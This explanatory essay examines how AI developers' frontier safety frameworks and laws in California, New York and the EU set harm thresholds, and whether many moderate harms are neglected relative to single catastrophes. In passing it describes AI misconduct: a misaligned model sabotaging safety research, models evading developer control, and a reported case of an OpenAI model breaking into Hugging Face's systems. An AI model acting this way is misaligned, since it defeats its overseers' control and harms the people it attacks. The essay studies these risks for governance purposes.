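# Many Moderate Harms or One Catastrophe: How AI Risk Frameworks Set Priorities

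## What exactly is being compared?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will identify and limit the most severe risks of its strongest models, known as frontier models. These risks are mostly catastrophes: terrorists building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or an AI system escaping its developers' control. Smaller harms are mostly covered by other policies. An attack that locks a hospital out of its computers for a week harms patients, but it isn't a catastrophe on that scale. The dispute is over whether many mid-sized harms close together, such as attacks on several hundred hospitals and firms in the same month, can do as much damage as one catastrophe, and whether frameworks that concentrate on catastrophes give them too little weight.

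METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its own policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write similar policies. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under a typical framework, if tests show that a model has worrying abilities, the developer must guard its weights (the files that hold what it has learned) more closely, restrict what users can get it to do, and hold back its release if the safeguards aren't ready. Developers first adopted these frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to write and publish one.

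The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, says these frameworks usually cover a narrow subset of risks that are both severe and irreversible. But METR notes that Cohere and NVIDIA give more attention to risks in particular fields of use, and NVIDIA's list of risks includes unlawful discrimination.

### What a model can do, and how bad an outcome must be

Frameworks contain two sorts of threshold, and discussions often confuse them. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's survey use them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for cybersecurity. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it can, for example, carry out a whole cyberattack by itself against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the upper one, Critical, if it can, for example, find and exploit unknown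 flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) contains the company's first Critical designation. OpenAI concluded from its evaluations that its Astra model had the capabilities that define the Critical threshold, given the right tools and access. It did not have to show that Astra had caused any damage, because a capability threshold depends on what a model can do.

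A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage above which a developer or lawmaker counts an outcome as catastrophic or severe. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserves the term "severe harm" for thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company was rewriting that framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no figures. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives existential threats as one example. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses for legal purposes, has a much lower threshold. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model's contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

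Those last words amount to a single-incident test, which counts harm towards the threshold only if it arises from one incident. From here on, "moderate harm" means harm that is serious for the people it affects but falls below the threshold when counted alone. Because the term is relative to the threshold, forty deaths in one hospital would be moderate under either of OpenAI's documents, although that is an odd use of the word.

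In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe how a developer could, in principle, derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The developer would first decide how much risk is too much, then map the pathways by which a model could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk exceeds the limit. By risk they mean likelihood and severity taken together, as in older industries. US aviation rules, for instance, allow no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing.

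AI developers did not appear to have clear limits of that kind when Koessler and colleagues wrote. The three researchers accept that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the only basis for decisions. So developers mostly test for capability, which is easier to measure, and use it as an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, how competent they are, and how well society has prepared, and capability tests don't measure these factors.

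### What responders can handle

Response capacity is the number of cases responders can handle properly in a given time. The responders may be hospitals, disaster agencies, or the security firms that help a company remove an intruder and restore its systems. Surge capacity is the extra response capacity they can add quickly when demand jumps.

The vocabulary comes largely from medicine. The American College of Emergency Physicians' *Health care system surge capacity recognition preparedness and response* treats surge capacity as a measurable ability to manage a sudden influx of patients. This ability depends on space, supplies, staff and a working system for managing the incident. A hospital with two hundred spare beds but no spare nurses can handle far fewer than two hundred extra patients.

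Planners usually divide the subject into three levels, which *Refining surge capacity* proposed as a common scheme:

- At conventional capacity, the hospital takes in a large number of casualties and still gives its usual care.
- At contingency capacity, it adapts its rooms, staffing and supplies, and patients notice little difference in their treatment.
- At crisis capacity, the standard of care itself drops significantly.

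ASPR TRACIE's *Hospital Readiness and Response*, a US government guidebook for hospitals, presents these as ranges on a single spectrum that a hospital may move along as conditions change. Because the definition of response capacity includes the word "properly", the limit falls somewhere near the start of the crisis range. Past that point, staff may still see every patient, but they are treating people worse than they know how to, and a count of patients seen would not show this. Overload means that cases arrive faster than response capacity can handle them.

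The limit is harder to quantify than to define, and there is no agreed figure for how many simultaneous emergencies a given country can absorb. *Health systems surge capacity*, a review of the academic literature, found considerable variation in how researchers define and apply the term "surge capacity", and a lack of detailed and comparable data. Most of that literature concerns the United States.

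### Two ways to define a disaster

People who study disasters have long had to decide whether size alone makes an event a disaster. The *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, gives the current United Nations definition, which the General Assembly adopted in 2017. A disaster is "a serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society" that can happen "at any scale" and results from hazardous events interacting with conditions of exposure, vulnerability and capacity. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss.

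Under an earlier UN wording, from 2009, a disruption was a disaster only if it exceeded the ability of the affected community or society to cope using its own resources. In the 2017 text, UNDRR no longer strictly requires this. It mentions coping in the notes, where it writes that the effect "may test or exceed" the capacity to cope and so may require outside help. According to a glossary from Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, the European climate platform CLIMATE-ADAPT still uses the older wording. The Council of Europe similarly defines a disaster as damage that local resources cannot relieve unaided.

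The same glossary includes a definition based on impact alone. Under the EU Civil Protection Mechanism, through which European countries send each other emergency help, a disaster is any situation that has or may have a severe impact on people, the environment or property. Numerical harm thresholds in AI frameworks are similar because they measure only the outcome, not the state of the people who have to deal with it.

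A coach crash that injures forty people shows how much the choice of standard matters. In a large city, it gives the ambulance service a busy evening. In a mountain valley with one ten-bed clinic, it is a disaster by the coping standard, but a standard based on the number of injured rates both crashes the same. The crash could also overwhelm the city if a fire across town had filled the emergency wards an hour earlier. A measure of size doesn't include these differences in capacity unless someone adds them.

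UNDRR takes the same approach to its categories of disaster. A small-scale disaster affects only local communities but requires help from beyond them, while a large-scale disaster affects a society and requires national or international help. UNDRR separates the two by who has to help, and sets no numerical threshold for either.

### One attack or two hundred

An invented case shows how these ideas differ. Suppose a single cyberattack shuts down a country's national payment system for a week. Cards fail, wages arrive late, small shops close, and the losses come to $3 billion. Now suppose instead that the payment system works normally that week, but two hundred separate attacks each shut down one hospital or one firm. An attack of that sort normally costs its victim about $15 million, so the two hundred together would also cost about $3 billion.

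The two weeks have equal total losses. Under a single-incident test with a $1 billion threshold, the payment attack qualifies, provided the lost trade counts as a loss under the exact wording, but none of the two hundred attacks comes close. Under OpenAI's 2025 standard of hundreds of billions of dollars, neither week qualifies. A capability threshold might give a different result again, because a model that could carry out the two hundred attacks by itself against reasonably well-defended targets would have reached OpenAI's High level regardless of the losses.

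The comparison also depends on how many responders are available. Suppose the country has sixty teams able to clean up after a serious intrusion, and each can take one case that week. If the payment operator is the only victim, it gets as many teams as it wants. In the other version, 140 victims wait, and some of them are hospitals whose patients are being driven to other hospitals that may also be shut. The $15 million figure came from ordinary weeks, when a victim could get help within hours, so the true cost of this week may be well over $3 billion. A payment outage can also overload people, including those working at food banks, bank branches and police stations. Which version strains the country more therefore depends on facts about the country as well as the size of the attacks.

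### Four claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that AI frameworks neglect smaller harms could mean any of four things:

1. The sum claim: moderate harms add up to a large total, and the frameworks ignore it.
2. The overload claim: harms that arrive together cost more than their sum, because responders run out of capacity.
3. The accumulation claim: a slow build-up of smaller harms can itself end in an irreversible catastrophe.
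4. The reform claim: developers and lawmakers should therefore change the frameworks.

Testing the sum claim requires adding up losses across many incidents, deciding how many of those incidents AI caused or worsened, and comparing the total with the expected losses from the catastrophes that frameworks cover. The word "ignore" also needs checking, because a company can address a harm outside its framework. OpenAI states that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its threshold, and Anthropic points to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Whether those efforts work well is a separate factual question.

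The overload claim depends on timing, so annual totals cannot establish it. If the two hundred attacks were spread over a year, they would come to about four a week, which sixty teams can manage easily. The total would still be $3 billion, but there would be no overload. Three attacks in one night, however, can swamp an island with one hospital and one computer technician, at a cost that would barely show in national statistics. The evidence has to come from when attacks arrive, measured response capacity, and what happens to people when attacks exceed that capacity.

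Testing the accumulation claim requires studying whether hospitals and firms recover fully between incidents or are left a little weaker each time, with less money in reserve and fewer experienced staff. Four attacks a week might never overload anyone and still weaken a health system over ten years. The terrible week in March might overload every team in the country but have no lasting effect by the following spring. The overload claim would then be true, but the week would not support the accumulation claim. According to UNDRR's notes, the impact of frequent disasters "could be cumulative, or become chronic". Chronic harm can still be reversible, however, and the accumulation claim needs evidence that the harm both builds up and becomes irreversible.

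The reform claim is about what people should do, so showing how much harm occurs is not enough to prove it. It also needs evidence that an AI developer can foresee and reduce such harms, that a safety framework is a good place to do it, and that the change would not do more harm than good. Someone could fully accept the sum, overload and accumulation claims and still conclude that the remedy is to hire more nurses, improve backups and expand the national cyber agency, leaving the frameworks as they are.

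A person could also reject all of those claims and still want the frameworks rewritten. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that developers set explicit limits on likelihood and severity, for reasons unrelated to overload. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults OpenAI because its capability thresholds are not explicitly linked to its own definition of severe harm. That criticism would apply even if a single catastrophe were the only harm worth worrying about.

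## What do AI risk frameworks count, and what falls below their thresholds?

The sum claim includes the charge that frameworks ignore moderate harms. Readers can check much of that charge against the frameworks themselves, which differ more than it suggests. The frameworks' wording also matters outside the companies that wrote them. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

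### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic sets the highest threshold for catastrophic risk. In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 8 July 2026, the company reserves the term for the most severe harms that advanced AI could do. Its examples are existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic chose not to adopt any statute's definition, and it handles legal thresholds, including California's, in separate compliance documents. A $900 million fraud would not destabilise a global system, and a $5 billion one probably wouldn't either.

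The policy is built around a table of capability thresholds with four rows:

1. Known chemical and biological weapons: the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
2. Novel chemical and biological weapons: the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19.
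3. Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: a model with wide access and some capacity for deceit could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developers did not intend.
4. Automated research: AI could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled its pace and automation plausibly explains much of the change.

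The table has no row for cyberattacks, so a model would not cross any of the four thresholds just by letting every small criminal gang run ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's computers until the victim pays) as well as an expert. Anthropic can still act on hacking through its Usage Policy, and its regular Risk Reports must cover the four threats in the table and may cover others. But the table does not require the company to strengthen its safeguards because ordinary attacks have become more common.

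The third row is unusual because the harm it describes is an increase in the probability of a global catastrophe. A model that sabotaged safety research in many small ways over a year could meet Anthropic's description if the combined effect was large enough and irreversible. The policy can therefore count small harms that add up, as long as they raise that probability.

Anthropic also adds up risk across models. Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports, introduced in February, quantify risk across all its deployed models. The reports come out every three to six months and include an overall assessment, so ten models that each pose a small risk of catastrophe should appear as a larger combined risk. The company applies similar reasoning to the industry, arguing that the total danger depends on what many developers do. In both cases, though, it counts only the chance of a catastrophe and leaves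 out losses from smaller incidents.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a lower bar and a more explicit filter. The company closely monitors an area of ability, which it calls a Tracked Category, only if the risk meets all five of the criteria that OpenAI adopted in April 2025:

1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: the company can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
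3. Severe: the harm could reach OpenAI's harm threshold of thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could have brought about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, with that sort of attacker, or for that cost.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harms at once, or the harms are inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

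Three areas pass: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

The fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, excludes more accumulating harm than any other. Suppose that AI-assisted fraud takes $2,000 from each of 100 million people over a year. The total of $200 billion is enough to meet the third criterion. Each victim feels the loss on the day it happens, but the total takes twelve months to build up, and in the meantime banks can refund customers and tighten their checks. The total harm is therefore hard to call instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI might reply that the severe harm is the sum of many immediate ones. The text doesn't strictly rule this out, but it isn't the natural reading.

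The criterion covers harm that is either sudden or irremediable, so it excludes only harm that is both slow and repairable. Many moderate harms fit that description, at least while there are enough people to repair them. Security firms can usually restore one hospital's records, but if two hundred hospitals need help in the same week, the firms may reach some only after patients have been harmed. Because a remedy that is feasible for each victim separately may not be feasible for all of them together, a large enough wave of routine attacks could arguably count as irremediable, though OpenAI leaves this open.

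The second criterion causes a less obvious problem, because the total harm from common misuse depends heavily on the number of users, which developers learn only after release. A test can show that a model writes convincing fraudulent messages, but not whether a thousand people or ten million will use it for that.

On the other hand, OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives amounts without requiring them to come from a single incident. An ordinary attack in the invented case of two hundred hospitals and firms costs $15 million. A little over 13,000 such attacks would cost $200 billion, and under the plain words of the definition they would count. The fourth criterion also supports counting them, because an old kind of crime can be "net new" if AI makes it possible on a new scale or at a new price.

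Persuasion is an example of a risk that the filter removes. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, had a threshold for models that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and because it thought many of the problems needed a response from society as a whole. It now deals with persuasion through rules on how its models behave and how people may use them, and by investigating influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found the argument wholly unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion often needs a social response, but did not think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility. His objection seems right on this point, because cyberattacks also need a response from society and OpenAI tracks those.

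### Where volume already counts

OpenAI's thresholds reflect accumulating harm more clearly than its criteria do. A model reaches the High level when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and the Critical level when it opens a new route "with no ready precedent". High therefore mostly covers increases in familiar risks.

In cybersecurity, OpenAI says a model at the High level could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". In biology, its concern is a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terror attacks using known agents. A framework based only on the size of the largest single event would not need to include volume or frequency. Once a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the associated risk before it releases the model.

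The move from High to Critical, however, depends on novelty and independence. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, or if it can devise new strategies for attacking well-defended targets from a general instruction. OpenAI's reason is that novel operations are usually the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. A model with neither ability would stay at High even if it multiplied ordinary ransomware attacks a hundredfold, however much damage resulted.

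The 2025 text calls for OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes part of that process. In August, when the company could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level, it paused internal work on Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security controls. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself.

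Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training on its latest models. The company attributed the slowdown both to the evidence about Astra and to an incident in which another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Under the 2025 text, a growing number of moderate harms would not by itself trigger anything comparable.

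Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was already rewriting that text in August because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. The basic design was still in use on 17 November, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has assessments for the same three Tracked Categories and refers to High and Critical levels.

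### The single-incident test

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how it meets its legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks, and the new document applies the relevant parts of it to those duties. The two use different definitions, and only the governance framework ties its figures, 50 deaths or $1 billion, to harm "arising from a single incident".

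That phrase comes from California. Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Either must arise from a single incident, and the model must be doing at least one of three things in that incident:

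- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

OpenAI's paraphrase is narrower than the California statute in one respect, because it counts only deaths while the statute also counts serious injuries. But it is also broader, because it covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, "including" those that meet the single-incident test, so a risk can count without meeting that test. Under this wording, a company could treat a wave of smaller attacks as a systemic risk, but it isn't required to.

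California's second item covers a cyberattack only if a model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang picks the victims, watches the model work and negotiates the ransom, the gang is arguably supervising it, so the attack might fall outside the definition even if it cost $2 billion. It would then count only if the gang also did something else on the list or the model escaped the gang's control.

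The Act also does not define where one incident ends and the next begins. Suppose a model writes a program that copies itself through a flaw in hospital software and disables forty hospitals overnight. People would naturally call this one incident with forty victims. If a gang uses the same flaw to break into one hospital a day for forty days, most people would probably call it forty incidents, or one campaign, even though the damage could be identical. A court would have to decide how to count the incidents, and its decision could determine whether the law treats the attacks together as a catastrophe.

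An earlier California bill avoided part of this problem. Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered at least $500 million of damage from "a cyberattack or series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". Prosecutors could therefore have added up the damage from several attacks, but only attacks on critical infrastructure. Legislators can write a cumulative test like this into a statute, though people would still argue about which attacks belong to a series.

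### Forty incidents of $900 million

Suppose that AI models contribute to forty separate incidents in one year, and each destroys $900 million of property. The total damage is $36 billion, but no incident meets a $1 billion single-incident threshold. One incident costing $1.1 billion would meet it, even though the forty incidents together do almost 33 times as much damage.

The arithmetic works for casualties too. Forty incidents that each kill 45 people leave 1,800 dead, and none exceeds 50 deaths.

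Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the forty losses can be added together, but their $36 billion total is still well below the threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. It would take 223 incidents of $900 million each to pass $200 billion. Under Anthropic's policy, no number of incidents is enough in itself. Together they must amount to something like the destabilisation of a global system, which 223 in a year might well do.

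As an argument against the California test, though, the example is weaker than it looks. The Act concerns the *risk* of a $1 billion incident, and damage is rarely so uniform. If models had already contributed to forty incidents of about $900 million each, a developer could hardly deny a foreseeable and material risk that the next would cost $1.1 billion. Each of the forty would fall below the threshold, but together they would be very good evidence of that risk, provided that they involved the kinds of conduct on California's list.

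Smaller incidents do not have this problem. At $15 million each, 2,400 attacks also cost $36 billion, but none comes near $1 billion. A developer could reasonably conclude from the whole record that attacks of this type almost never reach the threshold. The gap in a single-incident test is therefore widest for harms that are numerous and individually modest, such as fraud and ordinary ransomware, and is less of a concern for near misses.

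Like the two hundred attacks, the 2,400 attacks could require OpenAI to provide safeguards, because a model able to conduct them by itself could reach the company's High level. Ordinary criminal law also still applies to the attackers. OpenAI's governance framework places the ability to "automate and scale the volume of existing cyberattacks" in the middle of three tiers of cyber risk. It gives coordinated campaigns against several organisations as an example in the lowest tier, where a model offers little beyond public resources or helps with known methods.

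The governance framework also describes how OpenAI responds to safety incidents. Staff sort reports of possible incidents, investigate the cause, contain the damage and decide whether the law requires them to notify anyone. They may then review what happened to prevent similar incidents. This should catch a repeated fault, but the published procedure includes no running total of losses and no threshold at which many minor incidents count as a major one.

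### New York, Brussels and Google DeepMind

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or through a model's criminal conduct without meaningful human intervention. The definition did not refer to a single incident, so a lawyer could have argued that forty incidents enabled by one model should count together. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law.

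The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The risk must come from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from a model's reach alone, or from effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A small harm to each of fifty million users might qualify, but it would be very unlikely to meet the California test.

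The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, adds features that help to identify a systemic risk, including speed, difficulty of reversal, and effects that compound or cascade. A risk can be systemic without these contributing features, and having one is not enough to make it systemic. Harm cascades when one failure causes another, as when an attack on a power company shuts down a water plant, which then closes a hospital. The harm from forty unrelated frauds in the same month accumulates but does not cascade.

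The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework covers the same four. OpenAI removed persuasion, a category closely related to manipulation, from its own framework in 2025, but manipulation is in the company's legal document a year later. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand, which seems sensible for a harm that builds up through use.

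Reporting duties start much lower than harm thresholds. Signatories to the EU Code have ten days to report even a single death linked to their model. California's list of reportable incidents is shorter, but it includes any injury or death that results from loss of control of a model. From 2027, the state's emergency services office must publish an annual summary of the incidents reported to it. Neither arrangement requires developers to do more as incidents accumulate, but both could supply some of the records needed to test the sum claim.

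The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, sets capability thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. A model reaches the cyber threshold if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the sum of the possible harms, each multiplied by its probability. If a model makes an attack twice as frequent, the expected harm from that attack doubles, so the number of attacks counts in principle. But the threshold covers only high-impact attacks, so thousands of petty intrusions may not qualify, however much harm they do in total.

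### Missing probabilities

A harm threshold does not specify how likely an outcome may become before a developer has to act. Koessler and colleagues advise companies to set explicit limits on likelihood as well as severity, but most have not done so.

SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how developers manage risk, graded twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria in December 2025. Scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. One of the most common failings was not setting a quantitative risk tolerance, which states the probability of a given harm that the company would accept.

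OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In its governance framework, it considers "the scale and probability of harm" and allows for safety margins, but gives no figure for either. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that a model will not make catastrophe significantly more likely. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to keeping the absolute risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. It now treats the equivalent standard as a recommendation to the whole industry, which it cannot promise to meet alone. Neither version put a number on the acceptable level.

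*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on an online forum, made the related complaint that the 2025 framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how much assurance was enough. It did credit OpenAI with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together.

Developers have a respectable reason for not stating a probability, since nobody can reliably calculate the chance that a given model will lead to a pandemic. But without one, readers can't use the documents to compare catastrophes with moderate harms. A developer that tolerated a 1% yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster would be accepting an expected loss of $3 billion a year, and the forty incidents cost twelve times that. If the tolerated chance were one in ten thousand, the expected loss would be $30 million, and the forty incidents would cost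 1,200 times as much. These sums leave out deaths and anything irreversible, which is a large omission. Outsiders also can't tell which of the two comparisons is closer to the company's actual policy, or whether the company has one in mind.

### The thresholds side by side

The table gives the wording in the versions discussed above. "Cumulative harm" here means harm added up across separate incidents.

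| Document | Harm threshold | Single-incident test? | Treatment of cumulative harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (2026) | No figure; existential threats or destabilised global systems | No | Adds up catastrophic risk across models; leaves lesser harms to other policies |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No | High level covers volume of cyberattacks and frequency of biological or chemical attacks; fifth criterion tends to exclude slow, repairable harm |
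| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion, given as an included case | Yes, within that case | Middle cyber tier covers the scaling of existing attacks; no running total of losses |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (2025) | "Severe scale" | No | Expected harm rises with frequency, but only for high-impact attacks |
| California, Senate Bill 53 (2025) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Yes | None in the definition; annual summary of reported incidents from 2027 |
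| New York, RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | No | Left open; later amendments moved the Act closer to California's |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | No figure; significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale | No | Compounding or cascading effects help to identify a systemic risk |

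## Why do frameworks concentrate on single catastrophes?

Nearly all of these documents direct developers towards rare and very large events, although their harm thresholds range from $1 billion to hundreds of billions of dollars and Anthropic's has no figure. Four arguments support focusing on such events, but they don't all support the same threshold, so companies that rely on different arguments may need different thresholds.

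### The largest events may do most of the damage

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen in a year and the worst ten do two-thirds of the damage. A safety team with limited time should probably concentrate on incidents like those ten, because preventing all the other 990 would still leave most of the damage. If the worst ten do only a tenth of the damage, the team has much less reason to single them out.

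The answer depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in size divides the frequency by the same number. Statisticians often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution, which has a minimum loss m and an exponent a. The chance that an incident causes a loss greater than x is (m/x)^a. A lower exponent means extreme events are more common.

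If a is above 1, the worst fraction p of incidents causes this share of all loss:

share = p^((a − 1)/a)

Incidents larger than x account for a fraction (m/x)^(a − 1) of total loss. The worst fraction p of incidents are those larger than the size x at which (m/x)^a = p. At that size, m/x = p^(1/a), and substituting this into the first expression gives the formula.

| Exponent a | How much rarer incidents become when the size rises tenfold | Share of loss from the worst 1% |
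|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | About 13 times | About 66% |
| 1.5 | About 32 times | About 22% |
| 2 | 100 times | 10% |

At an exponent of 1 or below, the formula no longer works because the theoretical average loss is infinite.

Arguing that the largest events dominate therefore requires a measured exponent, and there isn't a reliable one for AI harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database has more than 1,000 cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. But the database contains only reported cases, and estimating an exponent would take a more complete record of losses.

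### Small disasters in the UN's records

Disaster agencies have much better records, which provide the best reply. These agencies call the danger from frequent small and medium-sized disasters, such as flash floods and landslides, extensive risk, and the danger from rare major ones, such as large earthquakes, intensive risk. According to *Intensive and extensive risk*, a page on the UN website PreventionWeb, UN researchers in 2015 classed a disaster as extensive if it killed fewer than 30 people and destroyed fewer than 600 houses. The page describes any such cut-off as arbitrary.

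UNDRR (2019) analysed 320,000 disaster records from 104 countries, covering 2005 to 2017. Smaller, "extensive" disasters caused 68% of the recorded economic losses, compared with 42% in UNDRR's earlier research. The agency suggested that governments had made progress against major disasters and should now focus on smaller ones. Some of the increase may instead come from changes in the sample, which covered more countries, a shorter period and additional hazards such as epidemics and industrial accidents.

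The 68% figure weakens the case for focusing on large events less than it first appears to. Extensive disasters made up 99.6% of the records, so the remaining 0.4% caused 32% of the losses. The average large disaster therefore cost more than a hundred times as much as the average small one. If the losses followed a Pareto distribution, these figures would imply an exponent of about 1.26, and the worst 1% of disasters would cause about 39% of all losses. This inference is rough, because the UN's cut-off is based on deaths and houses instead of cost, and the losses may not follow a Pareto distribution.

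In records from 85 countries and states, extensive disasters caused more than 45% of economic losses but only 14% of deaths (UNISDR, *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015*). A government would therefore have had good reason to work on small floods if it mainly wanted to protect homes and roads, but to concentrate on the largest disasters if it mainly wanted to save lives.

Even this varies by hazard. PreventionWeb describes an analysis of floods between 1976 and 2016 in 30 countries with many flood deaths. The smaller floods accounted for about 70% of the deaths, even though they killed 40 people on average and the larger ones killed 6,200. An average of 40 is above the usual limit of 30, so the analysts must have used a different cutoff.

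The UN's records also leave out some very large losses. The United States isn't in the 2019 sample, although it suffered most of the world's disaster losses in 2017. UNDRR's *Progress in achieving the global targets of the Sendai Framework* gives a total of $75 billion for 2017, but the insurers Munich Re and Swiss Re estimated more than $300 billion.

A short record can also miss rare disasters entirely. Suppose a city faces a flood that comes once in 200 years on average and would cost $100 billion. The expected loss is $500 million a year, but a 13-year record has only about a 6% chance of including the flood. In the other 94% of cases, an analyst who relied on the record would put the loss at zero. PreventionWeb says that most of the disasters that make up intensive risk haven't happened yet, so researchers have to use computer models.

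AI developers are in a worse position because the most capable models are only months old. The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence about how much of the eventual harm catastrophes will cause. Developers have good reason to take the largest events seriously, especially where lives are at stake, but they can't assume those events will cause most of the harm.

### Some losses are permanent

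People usually learn to manage a danger by suffering from it. Engineers investigate a bridge collapse and change the design of the next bridge. They could not do this after human extinction, or after a collapse from which civilisation never recovered.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for making existential risks a global priority in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the 99% war is larger than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far larger, because survivors of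 the 99% war could rebuild and have descendants for millions of years.

Bostrom calculates that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, then at least 10^16 people have yet to live. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would save 100 million of those lives in expectation. No plausible reduction in ordinary fraud or ransomware could match that benefit.

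A sceptic can object that nobody could detect such a tiny change in probability, so the same calculation would justify almost any project whose supporters claimed to have achieved it. But the case for preventing extinction doesn't need probabilities that small. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in six, and the chance of one from AI that doesn't share human aims at about one in ten. These are personal judgements, but even a chance from AI a hundred times lower would be one in a thousand.

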